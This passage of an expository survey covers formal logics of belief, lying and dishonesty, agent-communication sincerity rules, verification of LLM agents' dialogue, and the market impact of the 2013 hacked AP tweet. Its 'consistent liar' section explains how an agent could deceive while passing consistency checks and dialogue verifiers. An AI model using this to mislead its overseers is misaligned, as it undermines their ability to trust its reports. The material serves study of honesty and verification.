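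In a second version, member 1 has also stored that member 2 has stored the rules and results. Member 1 can then work out what member 2 believes about the votes, but cannot conclude that member 2 believes nothing else, because member 2 may have stored something more.

Deciding whether a sentence is true in a given state is PSPACE-complete, even if the sentence describes what would hold after an agent privately added something to its store. With ten members, the first version of the example has 2^8940 states, yet the program decided it in 0.25 seconds. A program that simply went through the states solved no case within ten minutes. The second version, with larger stores and more deeply nested beliefs, took 90.8 seconds with eight members, and the program failed with nine or ten.

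The results were fast partly because of the sentences tested. These were true with three members but false with more, and the program can show that a belief claim is false by finding a single counterexample. Its agents also lacked introspection, which de Lima and colleagues leave to future work.

### Adding up the beliefs of a group

Suppose one robot has stored "the door is locked" and another has stored "if the door is locked, the room is safe". Neither can derive that the room is safe alone, but they could if they pooled their stored sentences. Logicians call this distributed belief. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) add degrees to it by giving each stored sentence a weight. If several members have stored the same sentence, its weight for the group is the sum of their individual weights. A group believes a conclusion to degree k if the conclusion would still follow after removing any set of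 stored sentences whose total weight is at most k.

Suppose a robot stores "the door is locked" with weight 3 and the rule with weight 5. Removing the first sentence would remove the conclusion that the room is safe, so the robot believes the conclusion to degree 2. If a second robot stores "the door is locked" with weight 4, the group's weight for that sentence is 7. The rule is now the weaker premise, and the group believes the conclusion to degree 4.

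If the second robot has instead stored "the door is not locked" with weight 4, the group's store is inconsistent. The group must remove a weight of at least 3 to make the store consistent, and Lorini and Rozplokhas use this minimum as a measure of disagreement. Deciding whether a sentence of their logic can be true is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the 2018 logic without weights.

Lorini and Rozplokhas note that adding the weights treats agents as independent and equally important. Independence is a strong assumption for machines. If the second robot had copied the first robot's record, adding the weights would strengthen the group's belief without any new evidence about the door.

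### Belief boxes in language models

A developer can give a language model something like a store of beliefs by writing them into its prompt. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, call this a belief box and give each belief in it a strength from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They tested Llama-3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and told each agent how open-minded to be on a five-point scale. Agents told to be more open-minded generally changed their beliefs more often when they read an opposing argument.

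The persuasion experiment used 46 cases from Aporia, a dataset of arguments about whether an ethical rule applies to a situation. The target agent's box contained the losing side's view at strength 5, and its instructions were to be very open-minded. A second agent, the persuader, argued for the winning side's view over four rounds. The persuader's box contained that view, the opposite view or neither.

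With all three models, persuaders were more effective when the view they were defending was in their box at strength 5 than when it was there at strength 1. A strong opposite belief made them less effective than a weak one, except with Phi-4, where it made them slightly more effective. It is less clear whether having any belief in the box helps. With Llama-3.3, persuaders without one did worse than those with a weak belief on either side, but with Phi-4 they did better.

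Bilgin and colleagues also tested resistance to peer pressure. A target agent started with either the correct answer to one of 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, or the winning view in an Aporia case. One or more opponents argued against that belief for four rounds. Every belief started at strength 5, and all agents had instructions to be very open-minded. The table gives the percentage of targets that changed their belief.

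| Test and number of opponents | Llama-3.3 | Phi-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 opponent | 18.4 | 18.0 | 3.2 |
| MMLU, 3 opponents | 15.0 | 15.4 | 0.6 |
| Aporia, 1 opponent | 15.2 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Aporia, 2 opponents | 9.1 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| Aporia, 3 opponents | 10.9 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Aporia, 4 opponents | 8.3 | 47.0 | 0.8 |

Bilgin and colleagues conclude that the size of the opposing group matters, but the direction of the effect varies. On MMLU, targets changed their belief less often against three opponents than against one. On Aporia, only Phi-4 changed its belief clearly more often when the group was larger. More than half of the targets kept their belief in every condition, despite the instruction to be very open-minded. There was no comparison group of targets with empty boxes, so it is hard to tell how much of this resistance came from the box.

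In Lorini's semantics, a stored sentence is a belief by definition and always limits which states the agent considers possible, whereas a sentence in a prompt is only one influence on a model's output. With four opponents on Aporia, Phi-4 agents changed their belief in 47% of cases and GPT-4o-mini agents in under 1%, although their belief boxes started with the same beliefs at the same strength. A written store lets an outsider check whether an agent's statement matches it, but it does not guarantee that the agent will draw the obvious conclusions or act on them. The belief changes in these experiments are also self-reported, because the researchers prompted the model to rate the strength of its belief again after each round.

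## Lying announcements and what hearers come to believe

The persuaders in Bilgin and colleagues' experiment defended a view regardless of whether their belief box contained it, its opposite or neither. Logicians who study lying call these three kinds of speaker truth-tellers, liars and bluffers. They add announcements to the language of belief to work out what each kind leads a hearer to believe.

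### Why a lie needs its own rule

Public announcement logic began with truthful statements that everyone hears. The formula [!φ]ψ means "after a truthful announcement of φ, ψ is true". The announcement deletes every world where φ is false. This is the simple method of learning that failed when Sally opened the box, but it works if she is only unsure whether the marble is in the basket (p) or in the box, and somebody truthfully tells her which.

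Suppose the marble is in the box, but somebody tells her that it is in the basket (p). Deleting the worlds where p is false would delete the actual world. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, gives a more general reason why this rule cannot model lies. A successful lie has to create a false belief. But if all beliefs are correct at the start because every world has an arrow to itself, the worlds that survive the deletion keep those arrows, so all beliefs remain correct.

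The solution is to keep all the worlds and delete arrows. When Sally hears p, she loses every arrow that leads to a world where p is false, even if that world is the actual one. At first, she has arrows from both the box world w and the basket world v to each of the two worlds. Afterwards she has only an arrow from w to v and one from v to itself, as in the lamp model, so at w she falsely believes p. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld proposed this rule in 1997. When an announcement is true, deleting arrows gives hearers the same beliefs as deleting worlds.

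*On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, treats the speaker as an outside observer rather than an agent in the model, so it does not have to model the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Van Ditmarsch compares such a speaker to a god or a devil. The speaker is never wrong, so its lies are exactly its false statements. It also cannot bluff, because it is never unsure.

### Speakers who can be wrong or unsure

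Suppose instead that the speaker is Anne, who has beliefs of her own. Van Ditmarsch classifies her announcement of φ by what she believes when she makes it:

- She is truthful if she believes φ (Bₐφ).
- She is lying if she believes that φ is false (Bₐ¬φ).
- She is bluffing if she believes neither (¬Bₐφ ∧ ¬Bₐ¬φ).

If Anne's beliefs are consistent, exactly one of these holds. A truthful announcement can still be false if she is mistaken.

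In all three cases the announcement leaves Anne's arrows alone, while Sally keeps only her arrows to worlds where Anne believes φ. Sally therefore treats a lie as if it were truthful. Writing ¡ₐ for a lie by Anne and !ₐ for a truthful announcement by her, the axiom is

[¡ₐφ]Bₛψ ↔ (Bₐ¬φ → Bₛ[!ₐφ]ψ).

When Anne is in a position to lie that φ, her lie will make Sally believe ψ if and only if Sally already believes that ψ would be true after Anne truthfully announced φ.

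This rule assumes that hearers trust Anne to be sincere, but it doesn't assume that they trust her to be right. After hearing Anne say "the marble is in the basket", Sally believes that Anne believes it. Sally believes the marble is there only if she has ruled out every world where Anne believes this and is mistaken.

If Anne's lie were treated as an outsider's false announcement that Anne believes p, Anne would end up believing everything. She believes that p is false, and by introspection she doesn't believe p in any world she considers possible. The announcement would remove arrows to such worlds for Anne as well as her hearers, so she would have no arrows left.

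Van Ditmarsch applies the rule to an old riddle. Somebody whispers a whole number, possibly 0, to each of two players, Anne and Bill, who know that their numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number, which shows that she does not have 0. Bill then lies and says "I know your number".

If Bill had 1, he could have worked out that Anne has 2. Anne therefore believes him, concludes that he has 1, and announces that she knows his number. Her announcement is an honest mistake, but it tells Bill that she has 2, because if she had 4 she would have realised that he was lying. Bill now knows her number, so the sentence he used to lie has become true.

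### One lie and three hearers

Suppose Sally has correctly guessed that the marble is in the box and assumes that Anne knows where it is. Anne tells her that it is in the basket. Van Ditmarsch describes three ways for Sally to respond. *Dynamics of lying* (2014), the journal version of his work, calls the three corresponding kinds of hearer credulous, sceptical and belief revising.

A credulous hearer follows the rule above. Sally's only arrow from w leads back to w, where Anne does not believe p, so the rule removes it. Sally then has no arrows from w, which means she believes everything there. Further announcements cannot make her beliefs consistent again, because they only remove arrows.

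A sceptical hearer accepts an announcement only if she thinks it could be true. Sally thinks Anne's announcement cannot be true, so she still believes that the marble is in the box and concludes that Anne lied. If she had no opinion about what Anne believes, she could not tell whether Anne was lying, bluffing or mistaken.

A hearer can also learn something from a lie without believing it. Suppose Anne opens the number game by lying that she knows Bill's number. Bill has 3, so he knows that she has 2 or 4 and that she couldn't work out his number from either. But if she had 4, she would also have known that he would see through the lie. Van Ditmarsch notes that this gives Bill an informal reason to think she has 2.

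A revising hearer ranks worlds by plausibility, as in conditional doxastic logic. Sally ranks w above v, but she also ranks truth-telling as the most plausible kind of announcement, then bluffing, then lying, and this second ranking takes priority. Anne would be truthful at v and lying at w, so v becomes the most plausible world. Sally now believes that the marble is in the basket and that Anne believes so too.

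| Hearer | Belief about the marble | Belief about Anne |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | It is in the box and in the basket | She lied and she told the truth |
| Sceptical | It is in the box | She lied |
| Revising | It is in the basket | She told the truth |

The revising hearer's final belief depends on which worlds she ranks. If she had ruled out v, she would have kept her true belief. Suppose instead that her ranking included a third world, where the marble is in the box but Anne sincerely thinks it is in the basket, so that Anne is truthful there too. If Sally ranked this world above v, she would still believe that the marble is in the box and would conclude that Anne had made an honest mistake.

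The sceptical hearer does best here because the announcement is a lie and her belief is correct. If Sally had wrongly believed that the marble was in the basket and Anne had truthfully corrected her, the sceptical hearer would have kept the false belief, while the revising hearer would have given it up. None of these rules helps Sally decide whether Anne deserves to be believed.

### Lies that come true

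Bill's lie came true because of what Anne said next. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies statements that become true as soon as somebody announces them. The speaker is again an outsider, so a lie is a false announcement, and the hearers are again credulous.

Suppose again that Sally is unsure where the marble is, and that it is actually in the box. The speaker tells her, "The marble is in the basket, or you believe that it is" (p ∨ Bₛp).

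1. At the actual world w, p is false. Sally has arrows to both w and v, so she does not believe p either. The statement is false.
2. At v, p is true, so the statement is true there.
3. Sally drops her arrows to w and keeps those to v.
4. At w she now considers only v possible, so she believes p. This makes the second half of the statement true, and therefore the whole statement.

Sally's belief about the marble is false, but her belief in the speaker's statement is true.

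The trick does not work with "and". "The marble is in the basket, and you believe it is" is false at both w and v, because Sally does not believe p at either. After the announcement she has no arrows left, so she believes everything, but the statement is still false at w because the marble is in the box. If the marble had been in the basket, the statement would have become true, but only because Sally's beliefs had become inconsistent. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore focus mainly on believable true lies, which the hearer considers possible before they are announced.

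One classification sorts statements by how an announcement affects their truth value. A statement belongs to a type if the announcement has that type's effect on it in every model.

| Type | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | True | True | The marble is in the basket |
| Self-refuting | True | False | The marble is in the basket and you do not believe it |
| True lie | False | True | The marble is in the basket or you believe it is |
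| Impossible lie | False | False | The marble is in the basket |

"The marble is in the basket" appears twice because an announcement does not move the marble.

The first main result is that true lies depend on the conditions placed on belief. If arrows can run in any pattern, the only true lies are sentences that can never be false. An announcement changes nothing at a world with no arrows, so a statement that was false there would stay false. A true lie must therefore already be true at every such world. If a world's arrows lead only to worlds of this kind, the statement is true at all of them, so the announcement removes no arrows and the statement must already be true at the original world too. The same argument works for any finite number of steps, which is enough because whether a sentence is true depends only on what lies within a finite number of steps. In KD45 every world has an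 arrow, so the argument has no arrowless worlds to start from, and non-trivial examples of all four types exist.

For a single hearer, Ågotnes and colleagues also give a test that identifies every believable true lie from its form. The test rewrites the sentence without nested beliefs, then checks whether it could be false, believable and still false after the announcement. They leave the case of several hearers open.

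Some true lies become false if they are announced when already true. With two KD45 hearers, there is a sentence that can follow any infinite pattern of true and false as the speaker repeats it, given a suitable starting model for each pattern. But no sentence that can be false follows the pattern "false, false, true" whenever it starts out false. It would still be false after the first announcement, so the same rule would require it to be false after the second, when the pattern requires it to be true.

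The true lies in the table change only beliefs, but other lies come true by changing the facts. Ågotnes and colleagues describe two friends who are undecided about going to a party. Someone lies to each of them, saying that the other is going, so both go.

### Four kinds of dishonesty

These logics leave out what the speaker is trying to achieve. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) adds two operators to KD45 belief. Iₐφ means that Anne intends φ, and Cₐₛφ means that she communicates φ to Sally. Her statement is sincere if she believes φ (Cₐₛφ ∧ Bₐφ), so an honest error is a sincere but false statement.

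| Act | What Anne says | What Anne believes | What she intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | φ | φ is false | Sally believes φ |
| Bullshit | φ | Neither φ nor its negation | Nothing in particular |
| Withholding information | Not φ | φ is true | Sally does not believe φ |
| Half-truth | φ, but not that ψ is false | φ is true and ψ is false | Sally believes φ and infers ψ |

("Not φ" in the third row means she does not say φ, rather than that she denies it.) For a half-truth, Anne must also expect Sally to draw the inference, and must not think Sally already believes ψ.

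A job applicant who claims a skill he knows he lacks is lying, but one who wrongly thinks he has it is making an honest error. The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and its condition on belief is the same as van Ditmarsch's for bluffing. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without any view on whether they are a good investment. If the shares fall, the recommendation was not an honest error, because the consultant never believed it.

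An applicant who keeps quiet about his criminal record is withholding information, but one who has forgotten it is not. Withholding information can be acceptable, for example when a burglar asks where the valuables are.

Half-truths are closest to honest error, since everything the speaker says is sincere. John tells Mary that he has a permanent job, hoping she will infer that his income is secure and marry him. He does not mention that the company is nearly bankrupt. If he had not known this, Mary would have reached the same false conclusion, but he would have believed it too.

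Sakama and colleagues prove that any statement a speaker intends the hearer to believe is either sincere, a lie or bullshit. They also prove that nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs, so if the statement is "I believe p", it is either sincere or a lie. Suppose Anne is unsure whether p is true. If she says "p", she is bluffing. If she says "I believe p", she is saying something she thinks is false, because negative introspection ensures that she believes she does not believe p. Van Ditmarsch is uneasy about this and would prefer to call both statements bluffing, but the second result rules that out.

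In KD45, an agent also cannot be honestly mistaken about her own beliefs, as the equivalences in the first section show. So if Anne says "I believe p", intends Sally to accept this and does not believe p, she must be lying. This inference relies on both introspection axioms, so a hearer who catches a real speaker in an unfaithful report cannot safely conclude that the speaker lied.

### Falsity and the intention to deceive

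Sakama and colleagues follow Augustine and the philosopher James Mahon in allowing a lie to be true. On their definition, Ibbieta lied to the guards even though his comrade really was in the cemetery. They note that Tzouvaras instead requires the speaker to know the opposite of what he says, which makes every lie false. Van Ditmarsch also follows Augustine but remarks that someone whose lie turns out to be true could say, with some justification, that they had not really been lying.

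Augustine's view seems better for judging speakers. If lies had to be false, whether Ibbieta lied would depend on where his comrade was hiding, which has nothing to do with Ibbieta's state of mind. Falsity matters more to a hearer who wants to know where the comrade is.

The intention to deceive is harder to settle. Van Ditmarsch accepts it as part of lying but leaves it out of his logic, which therefore cannot distinguish a lie from a joke. Sakama and colleagues include it, but they need a second definition for speakers like the crime boss Maximilian, who intends only that his henchman believe that Maximilian believes φ (IₐBₛBₐφ). If saying φ also communicates "I believe φ", as theorists of speech often assume, Maximilian is telling an ordinary lie about his own belief.

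Even two definitions do not cover every case. Sakama and colleagues describe a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She may not care whether he believes this, as long as he believes that she can't talk. They treat her case separately, as a "lie with an objective".

The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that lying requires no intention to deceive. For example, a frightened witness may give evidence that he knows the whole court will recognise as false. He does not expect or intend anyone to believe him, yet it seems natural to call him a liar. Both of Mahon's definitions require an intention to deceive, which rules out jokes but also means that the witness is not lying.

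Whether a speaker lies depends only on the speaker, but whether the lie deceives also depends on the hearer. Anne's lie deceived the revising Sally but not the sceptical one. Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief, but their formula requires only that the lie cause the hearer to believe what the speaker said. By this formula, Ibbieta deceived the guards if they believed him, even though what he told them about his comrade was true.

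## Agent communication standards that require sincerity

The logics of lying describe what hearers come to believe when a speaker is insincere. Engineers who build software agents (programs that act for their users and exchange messages) can instead try to require sincerity in the rules of the language the agents use. In the late 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association of companies and universities, designed such a language. The version adopted as a standard (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 kinds of message, called communicative acts, by what the sender and receiver believe and intend.

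The language descends from Arcol, which was part of a system for conversations between a computer and its user. A program that answers its own user's questions has little reason to lie, but programs that trade with each other for different owners often have reason to.

### The inform act

Belief in the standard obeys KD45. FIPA adds a weaker attitude, Uφ, which an agent has if it is unsure about φ but thinks φ more likely than not. Each act has a feasibility precondition, which must hold for the agent to perform it, and a rational effect, which is what the agent hopes to achieve. When agent i sends agent j the message "inform φ", these are:

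- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Effect: Bⱼφ

Bifⱼφ means that j believes φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans towards one of them. So the sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it, but it doesn't have to find out what the receiver thinks. If the sender believes that the receiver leans towards φ, it should send "confirm φ" instead. If it thinks φ is false and believes that the receiver accepts φ or leans towards it, it should send "disconfirm φ". In FIPA's example, one agent uses "disconfirm" to tell another that a shark is not a mammal.

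According to FIPA, an agent that receives an inform with content φ is entitled to believe that the sender believes φ and wants the receiver to believe it too. The inform can still fail to have its effect, because whether the receiver goes on to believe φ depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability.

The formal model in the standard's annex leaves less choice about sincerity. Every agent in the model believes that if an act has just taken place, the lasting parts of that act's precondition hold. A receiver that sees an inform that φ therefore rules out every world where the sender doesn't believe φ, as Sally does under van Ditmarsch's rule for Anne's announcements. The receiver may still doubt φ, but it can never conclude that the sender has just lied to it.

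Since KD45 agents are never wrong about their own beliefs, "inform p" and "inform that I believe p" both require the sender to believe p. They differ in whether the sender wants the receiver to believe p or only that the sender believes it.

### An exchange about plums

Several of FIPA's examples come from a fruit market. Suppose a buying agent and a selling agent have this exchange there:

1. The buyer calls for proposals, asking at what price below $10 the seller would sell 50 boxes of plums.
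2. The seller proposes $5. Formally this is an inform, whose content is that if the buyer intends the sale at that price, the seller will intend it too.
3. The buyer asks whether the plums were picked this week (p). It may ask only if it neither believes nor leans towards either answer.
4. The seller informs the buyer that p. It must believe p, and must not believe that the buyer already has a view.
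5. The buyer rejects the proposal and gives as its reason that the price is too high. This is an inform as well, so the buyer must believe the reason it gives.

The seller in step 4 might have an accurate record of the harvest, have an out-of-date record, know that the plums are a month old, or have no record, and it would send the same message in each case. The seller with the out-of-date record has obeyed the standard, even though its statement is false, while the last two sellers have broken it. If the buyer opens a box and finds old plums, it learns that the statement was false, but it can't tell which of the last three cases applies.

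The rule limits how traders can bargain. In step 5, the buyer may not say that the price is too high if it thinks $5 is fair but hopes to get the plums for $4. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but treats such cases as outside the scope of the standard. An agent with confidential information can still refuse to answer.

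The rule applies to intermediaries too. If the seller asks a broker to inform the buyer that p, the broker must itself believe p before it sends the message. A broker that doesn't believe p can only tell the buyer that the seller wants the buyer to be informed that p.

### The objection that nobody can check

FIPA admits that it has not solved the problem of conformance testing, which means showing unambiguously that a program obeys the formal definitions. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, calls the semantics of a language verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. An observer can easily check that the seller's message has the right format, but would have to find out what the seller believes to check that the message is sincere.

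Access to the seller's code was not enough to test conformance. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, points out that the precondition of an inform can serve as a specification, so testing conformance becomes an ordinary problem of proving that a program meets its specification. But nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to arbitrary programs. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, likewise objects that even someone who knows every detail of how an agent is built cannot uniquely determine its beliefs.

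Suppose the seller's program has a variable that records the plums as three days old, and a pricing rule that discounts them as if they were a month old. An engineer could infer the seller's belief from either the variable or the prices, and the two would give different answers. If the program used one of Lorini's belief bases, its contents would by definition determine what the seller believes, and an auditor with access to them could check step 4. But an open market accepts agents from many designers, few of whom will have built them that way.

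Wooldridge's own solution replaces belief with a kind of knowledge that can be defined for any program. A program's local state is its current position in its code and the current values of its variables. The program knows φ if φ is true at every moment of the run when its local state is the same as it is now. An agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ in this sense. A verifier can then translate the system's programs into a logical formula and try to prove from it that every inform message meets this condition.

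This makes the rule precise but excludes fallible belief. The present moment is one of those at which the program has its present local state, so whatever the program knows is true now. A seller with an out-of-date record would therefore break the rule by reporting it honestly, so the rule no longer distinguishes an honest mistake from a lie. The verifier still needs the source code, which a competitor is unlikely to hand over. Wooldridge offers the language as a proof of concept for the approach, not as a serious rival to FIPA's.

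### Assertions as public commitments

Singh proposes to define messages by what they publicly commit the sender to. Raising your hand at an auction counts as a bid whether or not you meant to make one. Similarly, an agent that sends "inform p" takes on commitments whatever its private state. Each commitment has a debtor who makes it, a creditor to whom it is made, and a context, which is the group of agents within which it holds.

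Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh distinguishes three claims that a speaker makes with every message. For an inform, they become these commitments:

| Claim | What the sender is committed to | How an observer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | p is true | Look at the facts |
| Subjective | The sender believes p | Infer the sender's beliefs from its other statements and actions |
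| Practical | The sender has reason to know p | Appeal to an authority within the group |

The sender owes the objective and subjective commitments to the receiver, and the practical one to the whole group.

An observer can record these commitments as agents send messages. Suppose the seller tells one buyer that the plums were picked this week and, a minute later, tells another that the same plums have been in cold storage for a month. The record now contains two commitments that cannot both be met, so the observer can tell that the seller has violated at least one of them without inspecting the plums or the seller's code.

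But if the seller had received a corrected harvest record between the two messages, the contradiction would be a sign of honesty. Singh's system can allow for this because agents may cancel commitments, subject to further commitments about when and how. A market could require a seller to withdraw its earlier statement and notify everyone who relied on it.

A buyer cannot infer what a seller believes from the seller's commitments, because honest sellers, liars and bluffers all take on the same commitments when they send the same message. Singh largely accepts this. The subjective commitment does concern belief, but observers can check it reliably only by making strong assumptions about the agent's design and behaviour, so Singh concludes that it is unusable in open systems. Observers will detect insincerity mainly when a speaker contradicts itself.

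If the buyer only wants its money back when the plums turn out to be old, the objective commitment is enough. To predict what the seller will do next, it needs to know what the seller believes.

Commitments help least with statements of belief. When the seller says "I believe the plums were picked this week", the objective commitment is that the seller believes this, which the buyer can't check by inspecting the plums. Objective commitments were supposed to be easy to check, but this one is the same as the part of the meaning that Singh sets aside as uncheckable.

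So the objection shows that a market couldn't enforce a sincerity rule, but not that the rule is a bad one for designers to follow. Singh agrees that beliefs and intentions may be suitable for specifying how an agent is built.

### Checking what a language model has said

The same argument has come up again with agents built on large language models. Older agents often had explicit beliefs, goals and plans that a verifier could inspect. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, observe that language models don't represent these explicitly, and that even an agent that has followed a protocol so far may break it on its next turn. They propose verifying the dialogue instead of the agent.

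A verification agent either questions the language model directly or watches it talk to a person. Someone opens a topic, the participants make assertions about it, and they close the dialogue. Each assertion consists of supporting statements and a conclusion, and the verifier turns it into a rule leading from the support to the conclusion. These rules form the dialogue theory. The verifier then checks whether the dialogue theory, the rules of the protocol and the safety properties the model is supposed to satisfy together lead to a contradiction.

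In Nieves and colleagues' example, the model asserts that q because p, and then that r because q. The dialogue theory therefore contains a rule from p to q and another from q to r. If the safety properties require that r not follow from p, the check fails. Suppose p is "the plums are soft", q is "the plums are ripe" and r is "the plums are safe to eat". A shop might forbid its agent to infer safety from softness, since rotten plums are soft too. Neither assertion breaks this rule by itself, so a filter that checked one message at a time would miss the problem.

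The result depends on how the verifier writes the requirement. In classical logic, "if p then not r" does not contradict the two rules, because all three are true when p is false. They conflict only once somebody asserts p. The verifier could instead write "it is not the case that if p then r", which does contradict the rules, but in classical logic this also implies that p is true and r is false. Nieves and colleagues leave the choice of logic open, and a practical system would need one that can express "r must not follow from p" without implying that p is true or that r is false.

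A failed check also doesn't show what went wrong. The agent may have broken the protocol, made incoherent assertions or violated a safety property, or the properties themselves may be inadequate or too strict. The proposal is a position paper with no experiments, and its example skips the hardest step, which is translating ordinary conversation into rules reliably. Nieves and colleagues list this among the open problems. If the translation is wrong, the verifier will report contradictions that the agent never uttered, or miss ones that it did.

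### Do models stand by their own assertions?

Formal proofs avoid the translation problem because the model writes in logical notation from the start. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks that involve writing, checking and repairing proofs. The problems use abstract symbols, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A program checks each proof, ignoring small slips in notation and finding the first real error.

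A model that writes a step in a proof is asserting that the step follows from what came before. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared such steps with the same model's verdicts on the same inferences in isolation. For instance, a model might derive A from B and "if A then B" halfway through a proof, yet correctly answer that this inference is invalid when asked about it separately. Their Epistemic Stability Index measures how consistent a model's outputs are across related tasks like these.

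In tests, models often wrote steps that they could recognise as wrong when shown those steps alone. Some also reversed their verdicts partway through an answer. Even top-tier models were highly unstable, including on tasks where they scored well. On one proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%, while on another o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. These scores measure how often the proofs were correct, not whether a model would judge its own steps correct.

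In Singh's terms, a model that writes a step and later rejects it has made two conflicting commitments. The program can check the logic, so it is clear which of the two was wrong. It is much less clear what the model believed when it wrote the step. It may have had the right belief and failed to apply it in a long proof, as people do when they slip in algebra, or it may have had no settled belief that both outputs expressed. Nothing here suggests an intention to deceive, so instability is better evidence of unreliability than of lying.

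### The consistent liar

A set of statements is consistent if all of them are true in some possible world. A liar can therefore pass any consistency check by accurately describing a possible world that it doesn't believe is the real one. Suppose the seller believes the plums are a month old. It can tell every buyer that they were picked this week, quote the price of fresh plums and give a matching delivery date. As long as it keeps to this story and the story breaks no rule, neither an observer with a record of commitments nor a dialogue verifier will find anything wrong.

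More questions make this harder, because the story has to cover more facts, including some that buyers can inspect. But inspection tests only accuracy. The four sellers in the table all say consistently that the plums were picked this week.

| What the seller believes | When the plums were picked | Consistency check | Inspection of the plums | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked this week | This week | Pass | Pass | Yes |
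| Picked this week | Last month | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Picked last month | Last month | Pass | Fail | No |
| Picked last month | This week | Pass | Pass | No |

Like Ibbieta, the seller in the last row told a lie that happened to be true. Combining both checks doesn't help, since each faithful seller gets the same results as an unfaithful one. To tell them apart, the buyer needs evidence about the seller's beliefs, such as the harvest record it consulted, or an attempt to get rid of the plums before they rot. Such evidence is useful only to someone who knows how the seller uses its records and what it is trying to achieve.

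## The hacked Associated Press tweet and trust in a mistaken source

A buyer who cannot find out what a seller believes may judge the seller by past behavior. Many readers judge news agencies the same way, and on 23 April 2013 hackers exploited this. At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time, they used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, to falsely announce that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured.

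ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that AP employees disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and that Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had already fallen 0.95% within two minutes, according to Jiang, Naumov and Zhang's *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025). KQED cites a Reuters estimate that this wiped out $136.5 billion in value. Newsday (2013) reports a drop of 14 points, or about 0.9%, but says the fall and recovery together took about five seconds, much less than in other accounts. The Dow Jones index also fell by about 1%, and WYSU's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013) reports that it was clearly up for the day again by 1:45 p.m.

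Joseph Greco, formerly of Meridian Equity Partners, blamed the fall on computer programs that monitor news sites and trade by preset rules. This is one person's explanation and doesn't establish who sold. The fall also doesn't show how many traders believed the tweet, because a trader who knew it was false could still have sold, expecting others to believe it.

### Trusted and trustworthy data

Jiang and colleagues treat the tweet as a piece of data, t, whose value is its text. Their model has three possible worlds.

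| World | Subject of the tweet | White House | Is t trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | A wedding | Safe | Yes |
| w₂ (actual) | Two explosions | Safe | No |
| w₃ | Two explosions | Attacked | Yes |

Data are trustworthy at a world if they reflect how things are there, and trusted if somebody relies on them. The tweet was false, so it was not trustworthy even though the traders relied on it. An accurate tweet that everyone ignored would have been trustworthy but not trusted.

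The formula B⟨X,T⟩φ means that anyone who has the data X and trusts the data T believes φ. It is true at a world w if φ holds at every world that agrees with w on X and on everything published so far, and where all the data in T are trustworthy. If T is empty, the trustworthiness requirement rules out no worlds, and the formula expresses S5 knowledge.

Suppose a trader has no private data and trusts t. Before anyone publishes the tweet, the trader cannot tell the three worlds apart. The trader discards w₂, which leaves w₁ and w₃, and so has no view on whether the White House is safe. But the trader believes that if the tweet is about explosions, there have been explosions. This belief is false at w₂, so the trader is already mistaken there before reading the tweet.

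Once the tweet is public, its text rules out w₁. The trader still discards w₂, which leaves only w₃, and so believes there has been an attack. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the trader also believes that the US economy is about to decline.

The logic of truthful announcements cannot treat "there have been two explosions" as an announcement, because the claim is false. Jiang and colleagues instead announce the text of the tweet, which really is about explosions. Publishing the tweet therefore never rules out the actual world, but the trader rules it out by trusting the tweet.

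Anyone who knows the text in advance, as the hackers did, considers only w₂ and w₃ possible. At both, people who trust the AP will expect a decline once the tweet is public, so the hackers can predict what traders will believe, and could do so even if they did not know whether the tweet was true. The trader can't predict this because he still considers w₁ possible, where the tweet would be about a wedding and would cause no alarm.

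The logic also includes a strong form of introspection: anyone who has the data X knows what trust in T leads them to believe. A trader who sincerely said "I believe the White House has been attacked" would therefore be reporting their belief faithfully, though the belief itself would be false, as with Sally's statement about the marble.

### The Trust and Commutativity axioms

Jiang and colleagues give a complete set of axioms for this logic. The Trust axiom is

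B⟨X,T⟩(B⟨Y,T⟩φ → φ).

Someone who trusts T believes that if trust in T leads anyone to believe φ, then φ is true. This is because a person who trusts T considers only worlds where T is trustworthy, and any belief based on T at such a world must be true there.

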